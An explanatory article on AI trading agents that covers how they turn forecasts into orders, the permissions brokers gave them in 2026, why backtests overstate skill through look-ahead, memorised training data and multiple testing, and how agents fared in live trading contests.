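# Autonomous trading agents: when they should act on their own forecasts and how far to delegate to them

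## How a trading agent turns a forecast into an order

A trading agent is a program that asks an AI model what to buy or sell and can send the resulting orders itself. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the user instructs it in ordinary English. Software has traded automatically for decades, but mostly by following rules written in advance. A language model can also read a company's results, forecast its share price and trade on that forecast. A forecast is a statement about a future price or event, given as a direction, an expected return or a probability.

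Researchers began building complete trading agents around 2022. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which tested a full system on past, simulated or live markets. They describe a loop in which the agent takes in market information, recalls earlier experience, reasons about what to do, sends an order under risk limits and uses the outcome in its next decision. In 2026 several brokers opened customers' accounts to agents like these. The results depend partly on the agent's discretion, meaning the choices it can make (what to trade, when and how much) without a rule or a person deciding.

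### One trade from data to exit

Take an invented company, Halden Tools, whose shares trade at $50, and a customer whose agent can trade an account of $10,000.

The agent starts with Halden's share price, this morning's quarterly results and some news reports. The customer can pick these sources herself, a rule can fix the same list for every run, or the model can search for whatever looks relevant. Brokers have started selling extra data for agents to use. In September, the US brokerage app Robinhood (2026) announced its own in-app agents and listed add-ons that track options activity, share dealing by members of Congress and the weather, most of them for $10 a month.

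The model then finds that Halden's sales beat analysts' expectations and forecasts that the shares will reach $52 before they fall to $48. A person with a spreadsheet could make the same forecast, and so could a formula such as "shares that beat expectations keep rising for a month."

The model then states its confidence as 60%. It generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the customer shouldn't take it on trust. A rule could replace it with the share of similar past forecasts that came true, or the customer could lower it herself.

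Whether to trade depends on more than the 60%. If that figure is right and the shares end up at either $52 or $48, they are worth 0.6 × $52 + 0.4 × $48 = $50.40 today, 40 cents more than they cost. Traders call a gap between true worth and price an edge, and measure small gaps in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. Forty cents on $50 is 80 basis points.

Trading costs reduce this edge. Suppose buyers pay $50.05 and sellers receive $49.95. Buying now and selling later then costs 10 cents a share, or 20 basis points, which reduces the edge to 60. Commission-free trading doesn't remove this cost. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks, but The Information explained in July 2026 that trading firms and exchanges pay Robinhood for sending them customers' orders, and those firms aim to profit partly from the spread between the two prices.

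The remaining 60 basis points depend on the 60% forecast being right. The trade breaks even after costs at 52.5%, so an agent that states 60% but is right only 52% of the time loses money on average, even though it is right more often than not. Once the forecast exists, a written threshold can determine whether to trade, for example by requiring an estimated edge after costs of more than 50 basis points. Without such a threshold, the choice is left to the model or to a person who approves or rejects the proposal.

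The order also needs a size, which the model can choose, a rule can cap, or the customer can set trade by trade. Here the agent buys 40 shares for about $2,000, a fifth of the account. If the shares drop to $48, the customer loses roughly $84, and if the 60% forecast is right, her expected gain is $12. A $10 data subscription would use up most of that gain, so a small account needs many such trades to pay for its data. Size matters even more with leverage, which means borrowing money to hold a larger position. If she had borrowed another $10,000 and put all $20,000 into Halden, the same 4% fall would have cost her 8% of her own money.

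A market order buys at whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay. Here the agent sends a limit order for 40 shares at $50.05. Writing this order takes very little intelligence, so ordinary software can assemble it from the stock, the size and the price. There is a case for letting it do so, because a model could mistakenly write 400 instead of 40 and order ten times as many shares as intended.

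The last step is the exit, which the plan set at either $52 or $48. A stop order, which triggers a sale once the price falls to a chosen level, can handle the $48 exit automatically, although in a sudden drop the sale may go through at a worse price. The model could instead reconsider the position every morning. It could then respond to news, but it could also keep a losing position that the original plan would have closed. The customer can also step in if she is watching.

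### Reading the result

Suppose Halden does reach $52 within the month, a rise of 4%. If the whole stock market rose 3% and Halden usually moves in step with it, three of those four points came from market exposure, or beta, and a cheap index fund would also have earned them. The remaining point is alpha, the part of a return left after removing exposure to the market and to styles. Styles are groups of shares that tend to move together, such as those of small companies or recent winners. Only the alpha is evidence that the forecast was good, and one point on one trade could easily be luck.

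Over longer periods, investors compare returns with the risk taken to earn them. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of returns, usually per year. A strategy that earns 10% a year with volatility of 12%, when safe government bills pay 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Drawdown is how far an account has fallen from its highest value so far. An account that goes from $12,000 to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25% and needs a gain of 33% to return to $12,000.

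Some markets let an agent trade on its probability estimate more directly. A prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on "Halden reports higher sales next quarter" costs 55 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 55%, and an agent that estimates 60% expects to make 5 cents per contract before fees. It doesn't have to guess how the share price will react to the sales figure. When Robinhood (2026) first opened accounts to agents in May, it listed event contracts, its name for this product, among its planned additions.

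### Four ways to divide the decisions

In the simplest arrangement, software follows a fixed rule, such as "Sell anything that falls 15% below what I paid for it," without using a language model. Programs have followed such rules since long before chatbots existed.

An agent can also carry out its user's rule. Interactive Brokers' guide to its AI services, *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, includes the same 15% rule among its sample instructions to an AI model. The model now has to interpret the sentence, though a 15% threshold leaves little room for error. Looser wording leaves more room, as in The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), where a customer tells the agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. She thinks she has written a rule, but the agent has to decide how large a rise counts as dramatic.

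A third option is for the agent to propose trades and wait for approval. In June, Interactive Brokers (2026) launched a service in which Anthropic's Claude drafts trade instructions and the client approves each one. The forecast may be entirely the model's, but the client decides whether to trade. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the client reviews each instruction.

Finally, the agent can act on its own forecast. Another of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions asks the AI to manage a list of the top ten AI-themed stocks and refresh it weekly. The instruction doesn't define "top", so the model has to judge each week which companies belong on the list. Interactive Brokers puts both this request and the 15% rule under the heading Autonomous Trading, so a customer who turns on that service still decides how much discretion to give the agent through the wording of her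 instruction.

| Step | Software runs a fixed rule | Agent carries out the user's rule | Agent proposes, person approves | Agent acts on its own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Built into the rule | Built into the rule | Model | Model |
| Choice to trade | Rule | Rule, as the model reads it | Person | Model |
| Size | Rule | Rule, or the model where the rule is silent | Model suggests, person agrees | Model, within any cap |
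| Order | Software | Model | Model drafts, person releases | Model |
| Exit | Rule | Rule, as the model reads it | Model suggests, person agrees | Model |

The entry "built into the rule" means that the rule itself depends on a forecast, though people often talk as if rules avoid prediction. In its May launch, Robinhood suggested that an active trader could have an agent buy "oversold" stocks and sell them once they recover. That makes money only if such stocks tend to recover. Whoever wrote the rule made that forecast, perhaps years ago and perhaps about a different market. Selling at a 15% loss likewise makes most sense if shares that have fallen that far are likely to keep falling, or if the owner can't afford a larger loss.

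Because a rule is fixed, anyone can test it on past prices before risking money, and it will treat the same data the same way each time. A fresh forecast can use news that came out after the rule was written.

### What brokers offered in 2026

The new services mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard originally from Anthropic that lets an AI program call another company's tools. Robinhood's May beta used it to let customers connect agents they chose, at first for stocks only. The Information reported more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, and said customers were mostly experimenting and some used the accounts more for research than for trading. By 29 September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, or about one in 200.

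Robinhood announced a simpler version that day, which needs no technical setup. According to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. But Robinhood itself described the version as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers", along with Loops, a feature that has the agent repeat an instruction around the clock. One suggested Loop trades each morning if certain conditions hold. Another looks for opportunities overnight, which leaves far more to the model.

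Robinhood announced that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, and the number has been widely repeated, but the tools also include dozens of sources of market data and the customer's own portfolio. Across 150,000 accounts, the figure comes to about 200 uses per account per day. If these were all trades, every account would be buying or selling about once every two minutes of the regular stock-market session, whereas that many price checks by a program would be unremarkable. Robinhood gave no count of orders alongside the figure, so it can't show how much agents trade.

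Interactive Brokers (2026) followed on 21 October with Autonomous Trading, which removes the need to approve each order. The company planned to offer it to eligible clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean businesses, and it was not open to new sign-ups in Britain.

Both brokers keep the money an agent can trade separate from the customer's other holdings. A Robinhood agent can trade only what the customer has put into a dedicated account, although it can analyse the customer's other holdings on the platform. Interactive Brokers uses an "AI Partition" that accepts only cash. It also bars borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), which are the usual ways to lose more than the deposit.

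Robinhood's May version could trade without the customer's input on each order and notified her afterwards. The September version requires her approval for every trade by default, but she can turn this off at any time. She bears the losses either way, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). Roberts adds that users can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Interactive Brokers first asks for a trial period of at least ten trades over two weeks, each approved by hand. The trial is a sensible way to learn the interface, but it doesn't test the agent's forecasts, because the trades don't have to make money. Ten trades would also be too few to test them, since an agent that flipped a coin would get at least seven of the ten right about 17% of the time.

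Interactive Brokers slows down the orders that agents submit and accepts only day orders, which lapse if they don't fill by the end of the trading day. A stop order protecting the Halden position would therefore lapse every evening, and the agent would have to place it again the next morning. Revoking the agent's access doesn't cancel orders already waiting in the market, so a customer who does this may still end up with another trade. (Robinhood lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap.) Interactive Brokers also warns that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", can hand over full control of the account without any limits. This warning seems inconsistent with the promise of a separate partition, so it presumably concerns agents that log in as the customer and bypass the partition.

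Other firms give agents different permissions. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June. According to The News International, it lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments within limits the user sets. Charles Schwab was still running a limited pilot with a single AI model in October, and EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* reports that the model could not move client funds.

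Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the outside agents that customers connect, and Interactive Brokers says it does not review the output of any AI platform. Interactive Brokers' rules would stop the agent from borrowing to buy more Halden shares, but nobody there would check whether the agent's 60% forecast was right.

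## Why a good backtest is weak evidence of skill

A customer who wants to check the agent herself will probably start with a backtest, which replays past market data to see what a strategy would have earned. Suppose the agent that bought Halden Tools comes with a one-year backtest showing a Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be a strong result for a human fund manager. An agent with no skill could produce the same figure if the replay included news published after the simulated trading date, if the model's training data covered the test year, or if the developer tried a hundred versions and kept the best.

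### News that arrives too early

Look-ahead occurs when a backtest uses information that did not exist at the time of the simulated decision. It often results from how dates are handled. The US stock market normally closes at 16:00 New York time, and many companies publish their results just afterwards. If a researcher matches headlines to prices by calendar date, a headline from 16:05 is paired with the 16:00 price, and the simulated agent can buy on the news at a price set before it came out.

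*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect with a simple rule on large US stocks, as part of a benchmark called rta-bench-1. The rule buys for one day after a headline reports that a company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade on 2026 data. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang replayed each headline at its publication time and traded from the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 103.0 basis points per trade with calendar-date matching and lost 8.3 when replayed at their publication times.

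Showing an agent headlines too early inflates its backtested returns only if the backtest also fills its orders at the price from before the news. When Wang showed language-model agents the evening's headlines too early but still made them buy at the next open, their returns did not measurably improve, because the price had already moved by then. A reader judging a backtest therefore needs to know both when each headline became visible to the agent and what price the agent paid.

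Wang's benchmark includes a check for such leaks. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then tests whether everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made a decision. When the days were instead set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data, so a backtest can pass this kind of check and still contain leaks.

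Even the list of stocks in a backtest can contain information from the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Equal investments in all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but an investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would be on the list. Researchers call this survivorship bias, and it is worst when a backtest leaves out companies that later went bankrupt.

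### What the model already remembers

Correct timestamps don't make a backtest reliable if the model has already read about the test period. A language model learns from text up to a training cutoff, and that text includes many articles about which shares rose and why. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. For windows after its cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance.

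Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for the same effect in trading results. They ran five research agents on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, over one half-year in 2021 and another in late 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both. In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. However, two half-years can differ in many other ways, and all five agents used the same model on the same group of stocks, so their results aren't independent.

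In the same paper, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with a random walk. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is certainly a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the agents were reciting memorised patterns, as the researchers conclude. An agent that bought famous technology stocks regardless of the news would get the same score without remembering anything.

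Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, ran a better-controlled experiment. Fifteen models received monthly snapshots of US economic data and had to propose trading ideas, each with a direction. One version of the snapshot had no date or other clue to the period, while another added only the date. Jia compared how often the models predicted falls in crisis months, such as late 2008, with how often they did so in calm years. The economic data were the same in both versions, so if adding the date made a model predict falls more often in crisis months relative to calm years, the increase must have come from what the model knew about the period. All six models of the 2026 generation showed this effect, but none of the three 2024 models in which Jia could measure it did.

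Jia also gave the snapshots false dates, five and a half years from the true ones, and in the affected models the pessimism followed the false date. This is strong evidence of hindsight, but the experiment measured the models' views about the economy rather than their profits, so a customer can't use it to work out how much to subtract from a backtest's profits.

It is sensible to test only on dates after the vendor's stated cutoff, and to leave a gap after that date. Among seven models with a published cutoff and measurable recall, Jia found that recall ended three to eight months before the cutoff in five, at the cutoff in one and a month after it in the other. Stopping early only means that some usable test months are left out, but a model whose recall extends past the cutoff may remember a little of the test period.

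Asking the model what it knows is much less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) quizzed GPT-5 on dated facts such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. It answered 76% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score about 27%, but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. Some researchers instead tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. With GPT-5, that instruction left accuracy almost unchanged but cut claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, because the model labelled the same remembered answers as predictions.

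Researchers have also tried hiding company names and dates, with mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which models inferred the hidden names and dates from small clues. In another, trading on GPT-3.5's readings of headlines earned more with the names removed, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its readings more than hindsight had helped them.

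The cleanest remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test period. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of such models with different cutoff years and used them to predict next-day share returns from news between 2007 and 2023. A portfolio based on those predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.76 for an ordinary model that could have seen later text. The researchers conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is real. The true share could be higher, because some of ordinary models' advantage comes from training on far more text (about 31 times as much, in one comparison).

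Other work also suggests that look-ahead bias is modest. In *DatedGPT* (2026), when a model with no access to later text rated a headline one standard deviation more positively, the next-day return was 29.6 basis points higher, compared with 35.3 for Llama-2-7B, an ordinary model. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest bias in predicting returns from news.

So language models can find real information in the news, at least for the next day's returns. The much larger drop in *Profit Mirage* probably reflects a different task. Far more was written about Nvidia's rise in 2023 than about how a minor company's shares moved on a given day, so an agent that holds a few famous stocks for weeks at a time can recall much more from its training data. Its backtest therefore deserves a bigger discount, and the 54% may not apply to it.

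### The best of many tries

Suppose Halden's agent has clean data and a model that wasn't trained on data from the test year. Its developer writes a hundred versions of the prompt, backtests each one and shows customers the version that performed best.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated what to expect if none of the versions has any skill. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of N independent draws will average about

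(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a point on the normal curve, so that Z⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the value that 99% of draws fall below. The other two symbols are constants, with γ about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For N = 100 the two points on the curve are 2.33 and 2.68, which gives

0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.53

The backtest's Sharpe ratio of 2 is therefore lower than the average best result from a hundred useless versions. Even with ten versions, the best would average 1.57. A longer backtest helps because the expected best ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years, so the best of a hundred versions tested on five years of data would average about 1.13. But Bailey and colleagues calculate that, with five years of data, testing 45 versions is enough to expect a best ratio of 1 from luck alone.

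The formula assumes that the versions are independent. A hundred prompts that differ by a word or two will make many of the same trades, so they count as fewer than a hundred tries. But developers also tend to forget some of their tries, such as the stock they dropped from the list or the week they switched models. Even rerunning the same setup can give a different result. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in their random seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

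*VST* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents search together for profitable strategies, and reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. The paper warns that the search has inflated this figure, and that testing the chosen portfolios on reserved data protects against look-ahead but doesn't remove the effect of choosing among 852 candidates.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction. Their method compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the one that luck would give the best of N tries, which takes the place of zero as the benchmark. It also adjusts for returns that don't follow a normal distribution, since a strategy that earns a little every day and occasionally loses a lot can look safer than it is. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

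Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the measured ratio per period (per day for daily returns), SR₀ is the benchmark, and T is the number of returns. Skew measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme ones occur. Φ, the inverse of Z⁻¹, converts the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1.

Suppose the Halden agent's 252 daily returns follow a normal distribution, with a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If the developer tested only one version, the benchmark is zero and the formula gives an impressive 0.98. If that version was the best of a hundred, the benchmark rises to an annual ratio of about 2.5 and the result drops to 0.29, even though the trades are identical.

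A customer can't see those discarded versions, and the developer has an incentive to undercount them. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which studies strategies found by language models, software records every distinct strategy the search tested and uses the count as N. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) also kept a ledger, which had recorded 545 trials by the time the paper evaluated its planned strategies on 139 days of data. The benchmark was a daily ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and no strategy came close. That benchmark may be too strict, because most of the 545 trials were not trading results, but a backtest with a strict count is still more useful than one with no count.

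### How long a record has to be

Even an honest backtest of a single strategy takes a long time to show skill. The usual yardstick is the t-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of 2 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence that the result isn't luck. The formulas in Bailey and colleagues' paper imply that the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. So

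t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 reaches t = 2 after one year, and one with a ratio of 1 needs four years. At 0.5, the ratio of the example strategy in the previous section, it takes 16 years, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. Even after 16 years, a strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about an even chance of showing a t of 2 or more, because luck can push its measured ratio above or below 0.5. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) puts the requirement for 99.9% confidence at 43 years.

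Recording returns every minute instead of every day barely shortens the time needed to tell skill from luck, because the standard error depends mainly on the number of years. Spreading the money across many unrelated trades can shorten it, if each has an edge, because that raises the Sharpe ratio. Measuring alpha instead of total return doesn't solve the problem. In Wang's runs of about a year each, the typical standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of around 14% to be distinguishable from luck.

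By this measure, the half-year periods in *Profit Mirage* are very short. Each agent's annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4 in each period, so even a fall from 3 to 1.5 could easily be chance for a single agent. The direct tests of recall are better evidence that models remember past markets than the exact size of the fall in Sharpe ratios.

A model with a training cutoff in January 2026 has less than a year of market data that couldn't have been in its training set. If its true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5, its expected t-statistic over that period is below 0.5. Reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 would take 16 years, and the model will be obsolete long before then. Its developer can test it on older data instead, but the model may have memorized what happened in those markets.

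Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose the older data in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* Their testing system, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks, including those of companies that have since left the market. Earlier studies had tested trading agents on much less data. TradingAgents was tested on three stocks over three months, and FinMem on five stocks over six months.

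They first repeated an earlier test over the same six months. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68, but their runs produced 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, over the full two decades on stocks drawn from the S&P 500's historical membership lists.

| Strategy | Average Sharpe ratio, randomly chosen stocks | Low-volatility stocks: does it beat buying and holding? |
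|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | (0.70, the highest of all strategies) |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | No (0.24) |
| FinMem | −0.25 | No |

Buying and holding beat both agents by statistically significant margins on these two groups of stocks. FinAgent earned the highest annual return of any strategy on recent winners, at 14%, but it took so much risk that its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10. Its alpha there was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, meaning that luck alone would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time. None of the alphas the researchers measured was statistically significant.

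Both agents also traded too cautiously when the market rose and lost heavily when it fell. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, FinAgent averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.12, against 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, FinAgent averaged −0.38 and FinMem −0.97, against −0.28 for buying and holding.

The models' training data may well have covered much of this period. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that any memory of it should have helped the agents, which makes their failure more convincing. That seems right for these two agents, but both ran on models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do. Repeating the test on a newer model would answer that question only if the newer model also did badly. If it did well, nobody could tell how much of the profit came from skill rather than from training on more text about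 those twenty years.

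## What agents have earned in live trading

Live trading avoids the memory problem, because no model can have read about next week's prices. Since 2025, researchers and companies have run forward tests, in which they give an agent an account and record its results, on dozens of agents. Most agents that traded real money lost some of it. A few made a profit, but the tests have been too short to show whether they were skilled or lucky.

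### Six agents on Kalshi

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. The test ran for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received the current prices, its own positions and its recent results. It could then search the web, write notes for later and trade. All six agents chose from the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars. They had the same prompt, which told them to trade only when they expected a profit after fees.

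All six lost money. In the table, a settled position is one that the agent held until the event was decided.

| Model | Return | Trades | Settled positions that made money | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | 30.8% |
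| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 30.8% |

Every agent did worse than an account that never traded, which would have kept its $10,000. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a random trader alongside the agents, so it's hard to tell how much of the losses came from bad forecasts and how much from the cost of trading hundreds of times.

The test also covered a narrower range of skills than the list of contracts suggests. Weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each agent's settled positions, because Kalshi lists many temperature contracts and they settle quickly. So the results mostly show that a general-purpose model with web search couldn't out-forecast people betting on tomorrow's temperature. They are weaker evidence about how the same model would do with Halden's shares.

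Zhang and colleagues found no link between how much research an agent did and how well it performed. Claude Opus 4.5 processed the most text per decision and lost more than Grok 4.20, which processed the least. The researchers conclude that results depended mainly on how often an agent's first prediction on a market was right. But six models are too few to establish either point. The correlation between the models' rankings by return and by the share of settled positions that made money is 0.66, and luck alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in six. A modest benefit from extra research could also go undetected in a group this small.

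The software around the agents enforced hard limits, which a model can't change. No agent could spend more than 15% of its account on one market, borrow money or spend more than it had. The paper records no breach of these limits. They kept any single bet from emptying an account but didn't prevent large losses, because the 15% cap applied to each market separately. On 11 February, several of Grok 4.20's positions settled against it at once, and its account fell 9% in under five and a half hours. No rule stopped an agent after a given drawdown, so Gemini 3 Pro, which had lost 25% by mid-February, kept trading.

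From 9 February, the same six models also traded real money on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts. They lost an average of 1.1% in four weeks. Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but this looks too high. By their figures, the average Kalshi account was down 13.8% on 14 February and 24.0% on 9 March, so it lost about 12% of its remaining money between those dates.

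Even so, the agents did much better on Polymarket, and it isn't clear why. They may have picked better contracts, or the prices may have been more favourable. They may also have lost less because they traded less. Grok 4.1 Fast placed no trades there, and its 0% return was the best of the six.

### Why a correct forecast can lose money

On Polymarket, 71.4% of Grok 4.20's settled positions made money, yet its account fell by 1.85%.

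This can happen because the price of a contract is a forecast made by everyone who trades it. Suppose an agent buys ten different contracts at 90 cents each, and nine of them pay out $1. The agent was right 90% of the time, but it only broke even because it paid $9 and received $9. An agent that buys contracts at 20 cents makes money if it is right more than 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the score of a random guesser, but the better comparison is with the average price that the agent paid. A 31% success rate like GLM-4.7's could be very good or very bad, depending on that price.

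GLM-4.7's largest gain on a settled position was $18, while its largest loss was $368. It seems to have sold most of its winning positions early and sometimes held losing ones until they settled.

ThinkAdvisor reported in May 2026 on a benchmark from Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. That could help an analyst, but it may not help the customer trade. If other investors also expect Halden's earnings to rise, its share price will already be higher, so she profits only if her agent's forecast is better than theirs.

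The agents in *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran into this problem with a contract on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. On 13 October 2025, most of the 21 models tested switched from "no" to "yes" after two news reports that seemed relevant. The price hardly moved, so the switch earned nothing. Four days later, President Zelenskyy visited the White House and most of the agents increased their "yes" positions. The price rose and they made money. The news was public on both days, so the agents needed to know whether other traders had already reacted to it.

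Trading costs then reduce whatever edge is left. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices on prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents. If a contract costs 52 cents to buy and sells for 48 cents, an agent that correctly puts the chance at 55% expects to make 3 cents, before fees, by holding it until the outcome. If the agent revises its forecast an hour later and sells at the same prices, it loses 4 cents.

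The Kalshi agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and most of the models lost money on these exits on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents sold winners too soon or held losers too long. Part of the loss could instead come from the gap between the buying and selling prices, which an agent pays in full when it sells early.

An agent's order may also go unfilled. In *Prediction Arena*, the exchange frequently rejected live orders because nobody was willing to trade at the agent's price. Simulated trading usually ignores this problem. Four newer models traded with pretend money for the last three days of the test, and every order they placed went through. Among them, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. These results are not much evidence about either model, because they cover only three days and every order was filled.

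### Crypto, shares and currencies

The most famous contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its first season gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days, starting on 18 October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rise or fall with borrowed money. Every two or three minutes, each agent received prices and technical indicators for six coins, but no news.

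In trial runs before the contest, the agents traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 responded by asking for fewer and larger trades, each with a written exit plan. It also introduced leverage and told the agents to size their positions by their stated confidence. Sizing positions this way was risky, because Nof1 found that the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to how well they traded.

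One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how large the bets became. With about $10,300 in its account and a stated confidence of 72%, the agent bought bitcoin worth roughly $67,000. A fall of 1.5% would have triggered its stop order and cost it a tenth of the account. Bitcoin instead rose by 2.8% in under 16 hours. The agent stuck to its plan through 443 consecutive checks and made about $1,800 before fees, but it finished the season down 42%.

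ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek came second with $10,489. Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each lost between 42% and 59%. On ForkLog's figures, the six accounts together lost about 30% of their money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at more than 62%.

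The next season, Season 1.5, moved to US technology stocks. Eight models each entered four two-week contests with $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. The conditions varied by contest. For example, agents were told to trade defensively, shown how their rivals were doing or given high leverage. The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, as ThinkAdvisor reported. Losing a third of an account on large US companies in two weeks is hard without borrowing, so the size of the bets probably contributed as much to the losses as the forecasts did.

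Grok 4.20 did best. It made its highest return in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. It placed 158 trades there, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* repeats a claim from a post on X that Grok 4.20 ended the season up about 11% overall and was the only model in profit.

A university test had a better spread of results. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models began trading currencies, precious metals and a US share index in April 2026 with $100,000 each. After six weeks, Qwen3.5 Plus was up 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 was down 15.1%. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GPT-5.4 and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax had sizeable losses. The announcement is inconsistent, however, naming Qwen as the winner in one place and crediting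 Kimi with the strongest return in another. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while Qwen, Kimi and Seed made between 500 and 800. Trading less didn't guarantee a good result, since Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200 trades and wasn't among the leaders.

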